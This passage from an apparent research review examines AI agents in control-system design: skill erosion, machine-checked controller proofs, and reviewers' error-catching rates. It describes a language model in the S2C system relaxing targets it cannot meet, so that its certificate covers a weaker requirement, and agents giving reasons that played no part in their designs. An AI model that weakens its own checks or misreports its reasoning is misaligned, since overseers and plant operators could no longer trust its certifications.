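Finding polyps is largely visual, whereas checking an interlock takes reasoning about what a plant might do, so legal drafting may be a closer comparison. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted with AI and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the control group on that task. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but their work was more often either poor or good. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

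On this evidence, relying on AI agents is less of a risk to experienced engineers' skills than to beginners', at least over a few months. No study has followed experts for several years, so it is unknown what happens to the skills of an engineer who stops designing at 40 and reviews designs until retirement.

### How people use the help

Defenders of AI assistance reply that people lose skill when they have the AI do the work, and lose little when they use it to understand the work. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers in their AI group and sorted 24 of them by how they had used the assistant:

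| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
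| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The differences are large, but the groups are very small. The participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

There is a sign of this in the second fractions trial. Once the assistant was gone, people who had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the problems, and people who had asked for hints solved 76%. Those who had never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither of these last two groups had received any help from AI, so AI cannot explain the difference between them. The people who ignored the assistant were probably better at fractions or more determined, and similar differences could explain why people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

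Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to separate how often people ask for help from how much they think for themselves. They gave 124 adults puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. Everyone solved puzzles without help at the beginning and end. In between, two of the three groups could give up a small or large number of points to learn where one object belonged.

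The researchers measured skill as correctly placed objects per minute. It rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, by 1.66 where help was expensive and by 1.32 where it was cheap. Critics of AI help would predict this order, but the difference between the cheap group and the group without AI is statistically significant only by a lenient test. In a further analysis, people improved more if they spent a larger share of the time working alone before asking. Once the researchers took this into account, the number of requests made no difference. That fits the defenders' view, though here too people decided for themselves how long to work alone.

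Yao looked for the same pattern in several years of records from 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete for ratings. The records do not show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users whose signs of AI use were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Among users who had also reached elite contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and could be due to chance. Among newer programmers who reached the finals of one of these contests, those whose practice had shifted further towards these signs tended to be in higher-scoring teams.

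Yao's explanation is that the contests' qualifying rounds filter out people who have AI solve their practice problems, leaving those who use it to help them practise. This is plausible, but the measure is indirect, because good programmers solve problems at the first attempt too. The shift in practice also did not coincide neatly with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

Experiments that control the kind of help give firmer support. The largest that Fan describes is a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher on practice problems, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI, than students who never had access. Another group, whose GPT-4 was instructed to give hints and withhold solutions, scored 127% higher on the practice problems and showed no detectable loss on the exam.

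Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments, including this one, that steered learners towards a particular way of using the same tool. In four of them, steering learners to do more of the thinking raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In the other two, a tutor designed to guide students did no better than ChatGPT, and written advice stopped some students from pasting in questions but did not improve their exam results. Hints can also be too sparse. Fan describes a trial with 329 students in which those given only questions to reflect on revised their work much less often than those given direct instructions.

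The defenders are largely right that it matters how people use the tool. But in control engineering, the ways of using it that protect learning conflict with the reason for buying it. ABB's estimated savings, for example, come from having the model build the whole diagram. An engineer who asks for hints and wires the blocks by hand learns more but saves much less time. Similarly, in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who handed over all the coding finished first.

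### Attempts, practice and tests without AI

A possible compromise is for engineers to attempt the task before they see the agent's answer. For the fertiliser reactor, a junior engineer could write down when acid may flow, what should happen if the level transmitter fails and how operators restart the reactor, then compare these notes with the generated diagram. Writing the notes takes minutes, while building the diagram would take an hour or two. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that working alone before asking for help is worthwhile, but they did not assign anyone to work this way. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI judged and guided their attempts, and they improved by 0.98 SD on most measures. An agent could comment on an engineer's draft in the same way.

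But people under deadline will skip the attempt if they can get the finished diagram with one click. Employers could instead restrict the tool with separate levels of access, like those in Kersting and Benndorf's assistant, so that beginners can ask for advice but must write the code themselves.

An older proposal, from Bainbridge, is regular unaided practice, with operators controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was impossible, training on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast reactions need a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general ways of diagnosing problems as well as responses to known ones. Control engineers already test their logic on simulated controllers, and a senior colleague could put faults into one for practice.

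For design work, the equivalent would be to build some sections by hand. The extra time looks modest. By the estimates in ABB's study, ten sections take about 478 minutes with Spec2Control, including review. If engineers built one of the ten by hand, the total would rise to 559–601 minutes, and the time saved compared with building all ten by hand would fall from 63–72% to 56–65%.

No one knows whether one section in ten would be enough. The Polish doctors performed 47% of their examinations without AI after the system arrived, yet their unaided detection rate fell. Either something other than AI caused the fall, or frequent unaided work does not prevent this kind of loss. Practice may also help more when people get feedback on it. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, whereas an engineer can see a simulated tank overflow.

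The third remedy is to test people without AI. Work done with AI is a poor guide to what someone can do alone. In the puzzle experiment, predictions based on people's earlier performance with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. An employer could make the same mistake by promoting engineers to reviewer because of the diagrams they generated with AI. Yao therefore argues for AI-free assessment in both training and hiring, even where people practise with AI.

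Such tests need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so in the second pilot, after stricter warnings. It is also unclear whether testing makes people learn, because the Codeforces data fit two explanations equally well. Programmers who expect a contest without AI may practise harder, or the contests may pick out those who would have practised anyway. Testing can help a company hire one reviewer under either explanation, but it will help an industry develop a new generation of reviewers only if the first is correct.

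### The missing study of control engineers

No study seems to have measured what practising control engineers can do unaided before and after a period of working with agents. The closest is Fares and Herbold's study of four robot engineers, which did not test whether using the agent had changed their skill. The case for erosion in control engineering therefore rests on Bainbridge's reasoning and on experiments with other people doing other tasks.

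A study that could settle the matter would run for at least a year at companies that build control systems. Researchers would randomly assign engineers to build diagrams by hand, correct an agent's diagrams, or draft the interlocks themselves before seeing the agent's version. They would assign graduates and engineers with long experience separately, because graduates may fail to learn the skills and experienced engineers may forget them. They would also log how each engineer worked, since Fan warns that people can use a hint-giving tool passively and an answer-giving tool critically.

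Everyone would take the same kind of test at the start, halfway through, at the end and again some weeks later, always under supervision and without AI. In one part, the engineer would build a section from an unfamiliar narrative. In another, the engineer would say what was wrong with a finished diagram that had something missing, such as the reactor's lower limit on acid. Assessors would mark the answers without knowing which group each engineer belonged to, and a simulated plant would show whether the designs worked.

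The study would have to be fairly large. With a single test at the end, it would need about 80 engineers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.45 SD between them, and about 400 in each to detect 0.20 SD. Testing people at the start as well would reduce these numbers, but several companies would still probably have to take part. The study would also need to begin before the engineers start using agents, because no one can measure their earlier skills afterwards.

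## The view that mathematical proof can replace much of the checking

People who worry about lost skills assume that people will check the designs. If a computer can prove that a design meets its specification, it matters less whether the engineer who receives it could find a mistake.

Reviews and tests cover only some of the situations a controller will meet. Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ControlHarbor*, a benchmark of control tasks for coding agents, that a controller passing all 40 simulated trials could still fail up to 7.2% of the time, at 95% confidence. A proof covers every situation that the mathematical model allows, including those nobody thought to simulate. With a proof, the agent designing the controller also doesn't have to be reliable, because a separate program accepts or rejects each proposal and a bad one only wastes some computing time.

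Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers*, hope that people with no training in control theory will eventually describe what they need in plain language and receive a provably correct controller.

### From a request to an H-infinity bound

The H-infinity norm measures how strongly a control loop amplifies disturbances in the worst case. Let w be the disturbance, such as gusts on a car, and z the error it causes. A loop has a bound of γ if, starting from rest, every possible disturbance satisfies:

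∫ z² dt ≤ γ² ∫ w² dt

For a sine-wave disturbance of any frequency, this means the resulting wave in the error is at most γ times as high. With γ = 0.06, a disturbance of height 10 causes an error of at most 0.6.

Li and colleagues' system, S2C, gets from a request to such a bound in five steps:

1. A language model turns the request into numbers. Its instructions translate "fast" into a settling time of 2–3 seconds and "strongly reject" disturbances into a γ of 1.5–2.0.
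2. The program combines these numbers with a model of the plant, dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Ew and z = Cx + Du. Here x lists the quantities that describe the plant's current state, u is the command to the actuators, and A to E are known matrices. The controller has the form u = Kx, so designing it means choosing K.
3. A solver looks for a K, together with a matrix P that proves the bound, and makes γ as small as it can.
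4. Another program simulates the loop from 50 starting points and measures settling time, overshoot and the response to disturbances.
5. If the design misses a target, a language model revises the specification and the solver runs again, up to ten times.

A process with a single state shows what P does. Suppose that dx/dt = −x + u + w, which engineers write as the transfer function 1/(s+1), and that the controller is u = −19x. The loop then follows dx/dt = −20x + w. To prove a bound γ on x, it is enough to find a positive number P for which

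P² − 40γP + 1 < 0

For γ = 0.06, P = 1 gives 1 − 2.4 + 1 = −0.4. Because this is negative, the bound holds for every disturbance. The quantity x²/P behaves like stored energy, and the inequality makes it always grow more slowly than γw² − z²/γ. Since the stored energy starts at zero and can't become negative, adding up both sides over time gives the bound above. For γ below 0.05, no P works, because a constant disturbance comes through at one twentieth of its size.

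With several states, P becomes a matrix, and the test is whether a larger matrix built from P, γ and the plant model is negative definite, the matrix counterpart of a negative number. The test multiplies K and P together, which makes the search for them hard. Replacing the product KP with a single unknown, Y, turns the test into a linear matrix inequality, which standard software solves reliably. K is then calculated from Y and P. S2C adds a second inequality that makes disturbances die away fast enough for the requested settling time.

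Li and colleagues tested S2C with GPT-5 on 14 standard plant models with two to four states each, including aircraft, helicopters and a reactor. S2C found a stabilising controller for all 14, while a single run of the solver succeeded on 57% and a conventional PID tuning method on 50%. The median certified γ was 10% below the target. But success here only means that the loop is stable, and by the paper's classification 12 of the 14 plants are stable without a controller, so using no controller would have scored 86%.

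The worked example is more informative. The plant is unstable, and the request gave low overshoot a high priority:

| | Requested | First attempt | Sixth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | under 10% | 93.9% | 34.2% |
| Settling time | 16 s, with 2 s tolerance | 18.6 s | 15.9 s |
| Certified γ | under 20 | 14.64 | 18.00 |

The final controller has a valid certificate and more than three times the permitted overshoot. Overshoot isn't part of the inequality, so the solver didn't act to reduce it. GPT-5 correctly diagnosed this and recommended either accepting the design or changing the method. Step 5 also allows the language model to relax a target that the solver cannot meet. The certificate may then apply to a weaker requirement than the customer's, so somebody has to compare the two.

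### Proofs that a computer checks exactly

Solvers for matrix inequalities use rounded numbers, so a result very close to zero may have the wrong sign. Researchers have begun to rule this out with Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) provides a library of basic stability theorems that other people's proofs can build on. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose certificates, then proves them with Lean and automatic solvers.

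One of their examples has two state variables, x₁ and x₂. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a forbidden disc further out. The language model proposed a controller and the function W = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside a circle of radius 1. The proof needs four facts:

- The controller's commands stay within the actuators' limits.
- W is never negative in the starting region.
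- W is negative everywhere in the forbidden disc.
- On the circle itself, where W is zero, W is always increasing.

The last fact means that the system can't cross the circle on its way out. Automatic solvers proved the first three facts within time limits measured in seconds. They couldn't prove the fourth, which contains a cosine, so the language model tried to prove it in Lean, and its third attempt passed.

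The language model may write only the proof, not the statement to be proved, and a final audit rejects placeholders and extra assumptions. The model therefore can't succeed by proving something easier, as S2C in effect can by relaxing a target. Cao and colleagues obtained complete proofs for 81 of 105 systems. They also applied the exact conditions to seven certificates from an earlier method that had checked its results numerically, and four failed. An engineer who receives a "certified" controller should therefore ask how it was certified.

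### From the reactor's interlock to temporal logic

An H-infinity bound suits quantities such as speed and flow. For interlocks and sequences, researchers use linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The fertiliser reactor's interlock becomes:

always (acid flows → level > 20% and level < 90%)

Writing such formulas has traditionally been the engineer's job. Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, gave it to a language model, for problems in which a system must reach a target and avoid obstacles. A second agent checked the generated code for mismatches with the request, and symbolic control software then built the controller. The whole system succeeded on 80% of the problems, against 20% for language models used directly. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End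 Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, then extended the method to general temporal logic and demonstrated it on a simulated vehicle. For the reactor, it would work roughly like this:

1. A program divides the level into narrow bands. For each band and each valve command, it calculates every band that the level could reach by the next cycle.
2. A language model translates the narrative's sentence into a formula.
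3. Fixed rules turn the formula back into plain but clumsy English, and the user confirms that this is what they meant.
4. The program treats control as a game. The controller chooses a command, and the process then moves to whichever possible band is worst for the controller.
5. A solver works out from which bands the controller can keep the formula true whatever the process does, and which commands achieve this.

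When the level is just below 90%, an open acid valve could push it over the limit before the next cycle. The solver would therefore produce a controller that closes the valve slightly early, without anyone having to think of that case. If no controller can guarantee the requirements from the starting level, the program reports that it found none.

One formula is rarely enough, though, because a controller that never opens the acid valve satisfies the interlock. The engineer also has to specify what should happen, for instance that acid eventually flows whenever an operator requests it and the level stays within the limits.

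Bayat and colleagues tested the translation step on 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 68.98% correctly, and accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. On instructions for the vehicle, it managed 48.37%. Of the correct translations that the synthesis software could handle, 97.27% led to a controller, and all of those controllers met their specifications. The mathematics was therefore very dependable, but more than half of the vehicle formulas the language model would have supplied were wrong. A newer model would probably translate better. The English sentences were also partly at fault. After reviewing those that every model had got wrong, the researchers rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases in the test set.

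### A bound on wrong translations

Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, accept that translations will sometimes be wrong and try to limit how often a wrong one leads to a controller. Their program has a language model translate the same sentence ten times and groups the formulas that mean the same thing, even if they look different. It then combines the k largest groups into one stricter specification that requires all of them. If the solver finds a controller for this specification, the program returns it; otherwise it abstains.

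Suppose seven translations of the reactor sentence mean "acid flows only between 20% and 90%" and three mean "the level always stays between 20% and 90%". A controller that satisfies both readings is right whichever one the customer meant. But if the tank starts empty, it violates the second reading immediately, so no controller can satisfy both and the program abstains. A larger k protects against more misreadings but makes the program abstain more often.

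The program chooses k from a calibration set, which is a collection of requests whose correct formulas are already known. Bayat and Jungers used 300 specifications, each with several wordings. A request counts as a failure if the program returns a controller and the combined specification doesn't guarantee the correct one. The program picks the smallest k for which

(failures + 1) / (300 + 1) ≤ α

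where α is the risk that the user has chosen, and each specification counts as the average over its wordings. If no k qualifies, it abstains on every request. This gives the guarantee:

Probability (a controller is returned and violates the intended requirement) ≤ α

The guarantee assumes that new requests are exchangeable with the calibration requests, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order does not matter. A control narrative from a new contractor or an update to the language model could break this assumption. The guarantee also assumes that the synthesis is sound, meaning that every controller it produces satisfies the combined specification on the system in question. To use the method on a reactor, an expert would have to collect several hundred requirements for it and write the correct formula for each.

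Bayat and Jungers tested the method on 826 further specifications for the vehicle. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the risk for someone who has actually received a controller:

| Chosen α | Requests that led to a controller | Failures, as a share of all requests | Failures, as a share of returned controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 0.15 | 84.55% | 13.49% | 16.0% |
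| 0.20 | 86.33% | 16.40% | 19.0% |
| 0.25 | 89.54% | 22.89% | 25.6% |
| One translation, no guarantee | 88.54% | 22.68% | 25.6% |

At α = 0.15, the method cut failures from 22.68% to 13.49% of requests and returned only slightly fewer controllers. Some of these failures may be harmless, because a controller can happen to satisfy a requirement that its specification didn't guarantee. But 13.49% is still far too high for a plant, and at α = 0.10 the program rejected every request. Having the same model translate a request ten times helps little when it makes the same mistake each time. Even with all ten translations combined, the specification guaranteed the intended requirement in only 82.22% of cases.

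Lowering α provides less assurance than it seems to. With α = 0.05, the guarantee allows up to 50 expected failures in 1,000 requests but doesn't identify them, so it can't certify any single design. A returned controller can also have less than a 95% chance of being right. If the program answered only 100 of the 1,000 requests, half of its controllers could be wrong without breaking the bound. In this experiment, α = 0.05 would have produced no controllers, since even 0.10 was too strict. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 calibration examples, even if the program failed on none of them.

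### When the specification is wrong

NL2RCtrl deals with bad translations of a good requirement. A good translation of a bad requirement passes straight through.

If the reactor's tank starts empty, this design never fills it. In the diagram, the ratio controller controls both streams and may run only between the two limits, so neither stream starts and the level never rises. The rule against adding acid when the level is below 20% is therefore never broken, and a proof checker would certify the design. Asking the user to confirm the formula wouldn't reveal the fault, because the English version would match the narrative.

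An engineer who noticed the gap could add a requirement that the level eventually reach 50%. The solver would then find no controller that works from an empty tank, which is useful because it exposes the conflict before anyone builds the plant. Only someone who knows the process can tell which requirement should change, since operators may be meant to fill the bottom fifth by hand with the other stream, or the author of the narrative may have forgotten about start-up.

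Formal checks of PLC code have the same weakness. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) added model checking, which examines every state a program can reach, to a team of coding agents. With GPT-4o, the system passed 8 of 16 easy tasks and 2 of 7 harder ones. If the user supplies no formal properties to check, a language model writes them. In one published example, a lamp should be on when the first button is pressed and the second is not, and off otherwise. The property shown covers only the case in which the lamp must be on, so a program that left it on permanently would pass.

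Kim and colleagues later tested an adapted version of this system, using GPT-5.5, in their simulated plant. In that test, the gripper waited for a confirmation that could not come. Across the hard tasks, the version with verification completed about 12% of cases, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5 alone. The adapted version had a limited computing budget, so this result doesn't show that verification makes programs worse. But checking programs against properties the system had written itself didn't make up for a poor understanding of the plant.

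The opposite mistake is to drop formal properties and rely on tests. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared generated PLC programs with reference programs after every cycle. About 84% compiled, but only 72% behaved correctly. One program gave wrong outputs for two cycles before a reset hid the error, so a test that checked only the final outputs would have missed it. A formal property could have caught the error if someone had thought to write that property.

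### When the model of the plant is wrong

The small process from earlier, 1/(s+1) with a gain of 19, can also fail even though its certificate is valid. The loop is stable, and P = 1 proves the bound on disturbances. If an operator changes the target, the process settles 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, short of it. Suppose the real sensor, computer and valve also take 0.1 seconds to respond, and the model omits this delay. A PLC that runs its logic every 100 milliseconds can add about that much delay by itself.

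Stability depends on the crossover frequency, at which a signal that travels once around the loop comes back at its original strength:

- Crossover occurs where 19 / √(1 + ω²) = 1, so ω = √360, or about 19 radians per second.
- At that frequency, the process delays the signal by arctan(19), or about 87 degrees.
- The 0.1-second delay adds 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 radians, or about 109 degrees.
- The total phase is about −196 degrees.

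At a phase of −180 degrees, each correction arrives when the error has already reversed, so it pushes the process further off target. This loop is past that point, so its oscillations grow until a valve reaches its limit or something breaks. Without the delay, the loop has a large phase margin of 93 degrees, but a delay of 0.086 seconds is enough to use it up. The certificate is correct for a process without the delay.

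Lowering the gain to 10 would restore a margin of about 39 degrees, but the steady error would rise to 9%. An engineer would more likely choose a lower gain and add the integral term, which removes the steady error. A solver restricted to proportional control cannot produce this design, just as S2C could not reach the overshoot target with the one type of controller it had.

Supporters of proof can fairly reply that the delay belongs in the model. Control theorists have long had methods for proving that a controller works for a range of plants. S2C doesn't yet use these methods or account for actuator limits, but later systems could. Someone would still have to decide which delays and variations to include, and how large they might be.

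ControlHarbor suggests that agents don't reliably do this unprompted. It used simulated tests rather than proofs, but the problem is the same. In three of nine sessions, an agent designed a controller for a walking robot that reached at least 90% of a trained reference controller's score. All three controllers failed when the motors were 20% weaker. Wei and colleagues then set a slower task that explicitly required the robot to cope with such changes, and two of nine sessions succeeded.

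### The skills that remain

Where a proof exists, engineers no longer need to calculate margins by hand, run repeated simulations to look for a forgotten case, or trace an interlock's wiring to confirm that it follows its rule. The case for proof is convincing on this point, because these tasks take up much of a design review and people, unlike software, tire of them.

Other skills become more important because the proof depends on them. Engineers have to state what must eventually happen as well as what must never happen. They have to read a formal specification, or its English version, and notice what it leaves out. They need to know how the real plant differs from its model, for example because of slow valves, sampling delays and worn motors. They also need enough control theory to understand what a certificate covers, since a bound on disturbances doesn't limit overshoot.

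Most of this knowledge comes from designing and commissioning plants, so proof doesn't remove the worry about the next generation. It does move the point where expertise matters most from the review at the end to the specification and the model at the start. It might also help beginners learn, because a solver that rejects a specification or finds a case that breaks a design gives them feedback they wouldn't get from reading a finished diagram. No one seems to have tested whether people learn from that feedback.

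Few plant designs currently come with any proof. The certified examples are small, and even LLM2Cert left 24 of its 105 systems unproved. Before a company can rely on a solver's results, safety standards also require tool qualification, which is evidence that a design tool can be trusted for a stated use. Most generated designs therefore still depend on a person to find the errors.

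## Whether engineers can catch the errors in a generated design

The skills engineers need, and how much their signature on a design means, depend on how many of its errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch nearly all of them, engineers can leave design to agents and concentrate on staying good reviewers, and whoever signs the design has good reason to. But if reviewers miss a large share, the signature shows only that someone reviewed the design.

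### What a reviewer cannot see

An engineer who wires the fertiliser reactor's interlock makes many small decisions. They might first connect the level reading straight to the acid valve, notice in simulation that the valve chatters when the level hovers around 90%, and add a short delay. The finished diagram shows the delay, but not the problem it solved or the versions the engineer threw away. A reviewer can ask the engineer about those. An agent will also give a reason when asked, but that reason may have played no part in the design.

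Missing parts are harder to find than wrong ones. A reviewer can compare each block with the control narrative and stop after the last block, but a search for blocks that ought to be there has no natural end. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, describes this problem in hazard analysis, where engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone. Starting from an AI's list affects them in four ways:

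- The list sets the categories, so hazards that don't fit them are harder to think of.
- Checking what is on the list makes visible progress, so it crowds out the search for what is missing. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60–70% of the effort.
- Engineers doubt themselves when they find a hazard that the AI left out.
- Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the analysis.

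The argument is theoretical, and the 60–70% is Siddique's own estimate, not a measurement.

Language models also write in the same tidy style whether or not the content is right. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025), a study of systems engineering documents generated by AI, warns that a well-constructed document can be seriously misleading. The models it tested are out of date, but newer ones write at least as smoothly.

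Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as by approving a high alarm of 95% when the narrative specifies 90%. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, such as an absent lower limit.

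### Students checking an engineering calculation

The most direct evidence on engineering calculations comes from students. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, gave a power systems class at Georgia Tech a wrong answer from ChatGPT and asked the students to find, explain and correct the errors. The task was to choose an inductor and a switched capacitor that would together cancel as much as possible of a load's reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. It varied between −36 and 60 volt-amperes reactive (VAr).

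ChatGPT's o1 model chose components that cancelled the reactive power exactly at the two ends of the range, which left up to 48 VAr in the middle. Cancelling it at −12 and 36 VAr would have left at most 24 VAr. The model's arithmetic was mostly right, but its strategy was wrong. Its answer also gave the wrong amount for the remaining reactive power and included the false claim that no better design was possible.

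Of 30 students, 11 found all three errors, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%, even though they knew there were errors. About a year and a half earlier, in autumn 2023, 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of the errors in the older GPT-4's answer to a similar problem. That answer contained nearly a dozen errors, many of them obvious.

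The classes and problems differed, but the results suggest that the errors better models make are harder to spot. Better models also make fewer errors. OpenAI's o3, released at the end of the 2025 course, solved both problems essentially correctly. Whether engineers miss more or fewer errors in review therefore depends on which effect is larger.

Research on generated hazard analyses has focused on how often the AI is wrong. Siddique cites a study in which an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. That figure does not show how many of the errors a reviewer working to a deadline would catch.

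### Programmers checking an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured whether people catch such errors in software. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

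They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The researchers traced what happened in each case:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

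In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. For the reactor, anyone who had read the narrative would test raising the level past 90%, but that wouldn't expose the gap. Starting with an empty tank would, though it takes some knowledge of plants to think of that test.

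Participants who rated themselves as more skilled programmers fixed far more of the defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Confidence was a poor guide to success, because in 34 of the 43 failures the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Results also varied by task, from 8% of defects fixed in the hardest to 75% in the easiest.

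Reviewers also miss many errors in human work. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted issues in ordinary programs and had 29 developers review them. The median review found half of the issues, most of which concerned structure or documentation rather than behaviour. Years of experience had no significant effect, perhaps because nearly all the participants were working professionals. Unlike an AI agent, though, a human designer has usually thought about the plant before the reviewer sees the diagram.

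Reviewers do not seem to check code less carefully when they believe a machine wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners spent longer looking at the code with that label, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure how many faults the practitioners found.

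Unwritten requirements are especially easy to miss. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that any user could edit anyone else's profile, and the other asked the AI whether there were further concerns.

### How far expertise protects a reviewer

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

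Other studies are more encouraging. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong estimate in 29. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the 7% isn't comparable with the radiologists' figures. The pathology experts had also made their own estimates before they saw the AI's. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, where experts did tasks from their real work. Several of the studies that found bias used paid online workers with no stake in the answer.

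Unless a company measures how many errors its engineers catch, it has no basis for assuming a rate of 95%. A skilled control engineer would probably do better than the average participant in the Python experiment, because control engineers have a stake in the result and most of them know their plants. But the advanced programmers fixed only 57.1% of the defects, and the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

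### From a catch rate to errors in a plant

In ABB's test of Spec2Control, 5 of 173 alarm settings were wrong, or 2.9%. At the same rate, a plant with 500 settings would have about 14 wrong ones. The number left after review is:

errors left = 500 × 0.029 × (1 − share caught)

| Share of errors caught | Errors left, on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 39%, as in the Python experiment | about 9 | under 0.1% |
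| 50% | about 7 | under 0.1% |
| 80% | about 3 | 6% |
| 95% | about 1 | 49% |

The 14 is itself uncertain. A test on 173 settings is compatible with anything from about 5 to about 33 wrong ones in 500.

The calculation also assumes that every setting is equally likely to be wrong, that every error is equally likely to be caught, and that errors are made and caught independently of one another. The averages still hold if errors cluster somewhat, but the figures in the last column don't. For example, if an agent misreads a sentence that applies to ten similar tanks, it gets all ten settings wrong, and a reviewer who reads the sentence the same way passes all ten.

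Independence matters even more when a company adds a second reviewer. If each reviewer catches 80% of the 14 errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 4%, or about 0.6 errors on average. But if 11 of the errors are obvious and the other three are alarms the agent left out, neither reviewer may think to look for the missing alarms. Each would still catch about 80% of the errors, but together they would miss all three alarms.

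Some wrong alarm settings do little harm because they only make a message reach the operator slightly late. In the reactor, however, the interlock takes its limits from the alarms on the level transmitter. If the high alarm is set to 95% by mistake, acid keeps flowing until the level reaches 95%.

### Ways of helping the reviewer

Researchers have tested some forms of support with people, but mostly outside control engineering:

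| Support | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Working out the answer before seeing the AI's | Tested with people in other kinds of decision |
| Questioning an AI auditor | Tested with scientists |
| Flagging uncertain parts | Tested with people in handwriting recognition and programming |
| Simulation and layered validation | Tested on generated PLC code, but scored by software |
| Access ladder | Demonstrated on one small machine |

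**Independent recalculation.** *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on an AI when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. Siddique likewise wants engineers to analyse hazards on their own before comparing their results with the AI's. For the 500 alarm settings, an engineer could list the values from the narrative without opening the generated diagram, and a simple program could then compare them with the diagram's values. The comparison would miss only errors that appear in both. This takes longer than reading the agent's list, but much less time than building the diagrams.

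One of the Georgia Tech students solved the circuit problem without looking at ChatGPT's answer, got the same wrong result and did not know how to proceed. Talkington and Molzahn suspect that recent models often make the same conceptual mistakes as students. If so, a junior engineer's recalculation provides less protection than it would if the engineer's errors were independent of the model's.

**AI auditors.** Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, built a research agent that saves every step of its work, and an auditor agent that answers scientists' questions about that record. Scientists working with the auditor identified 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed by hand. A similar record for a control design would give engineers some of the design history that a finished diagram lacks.

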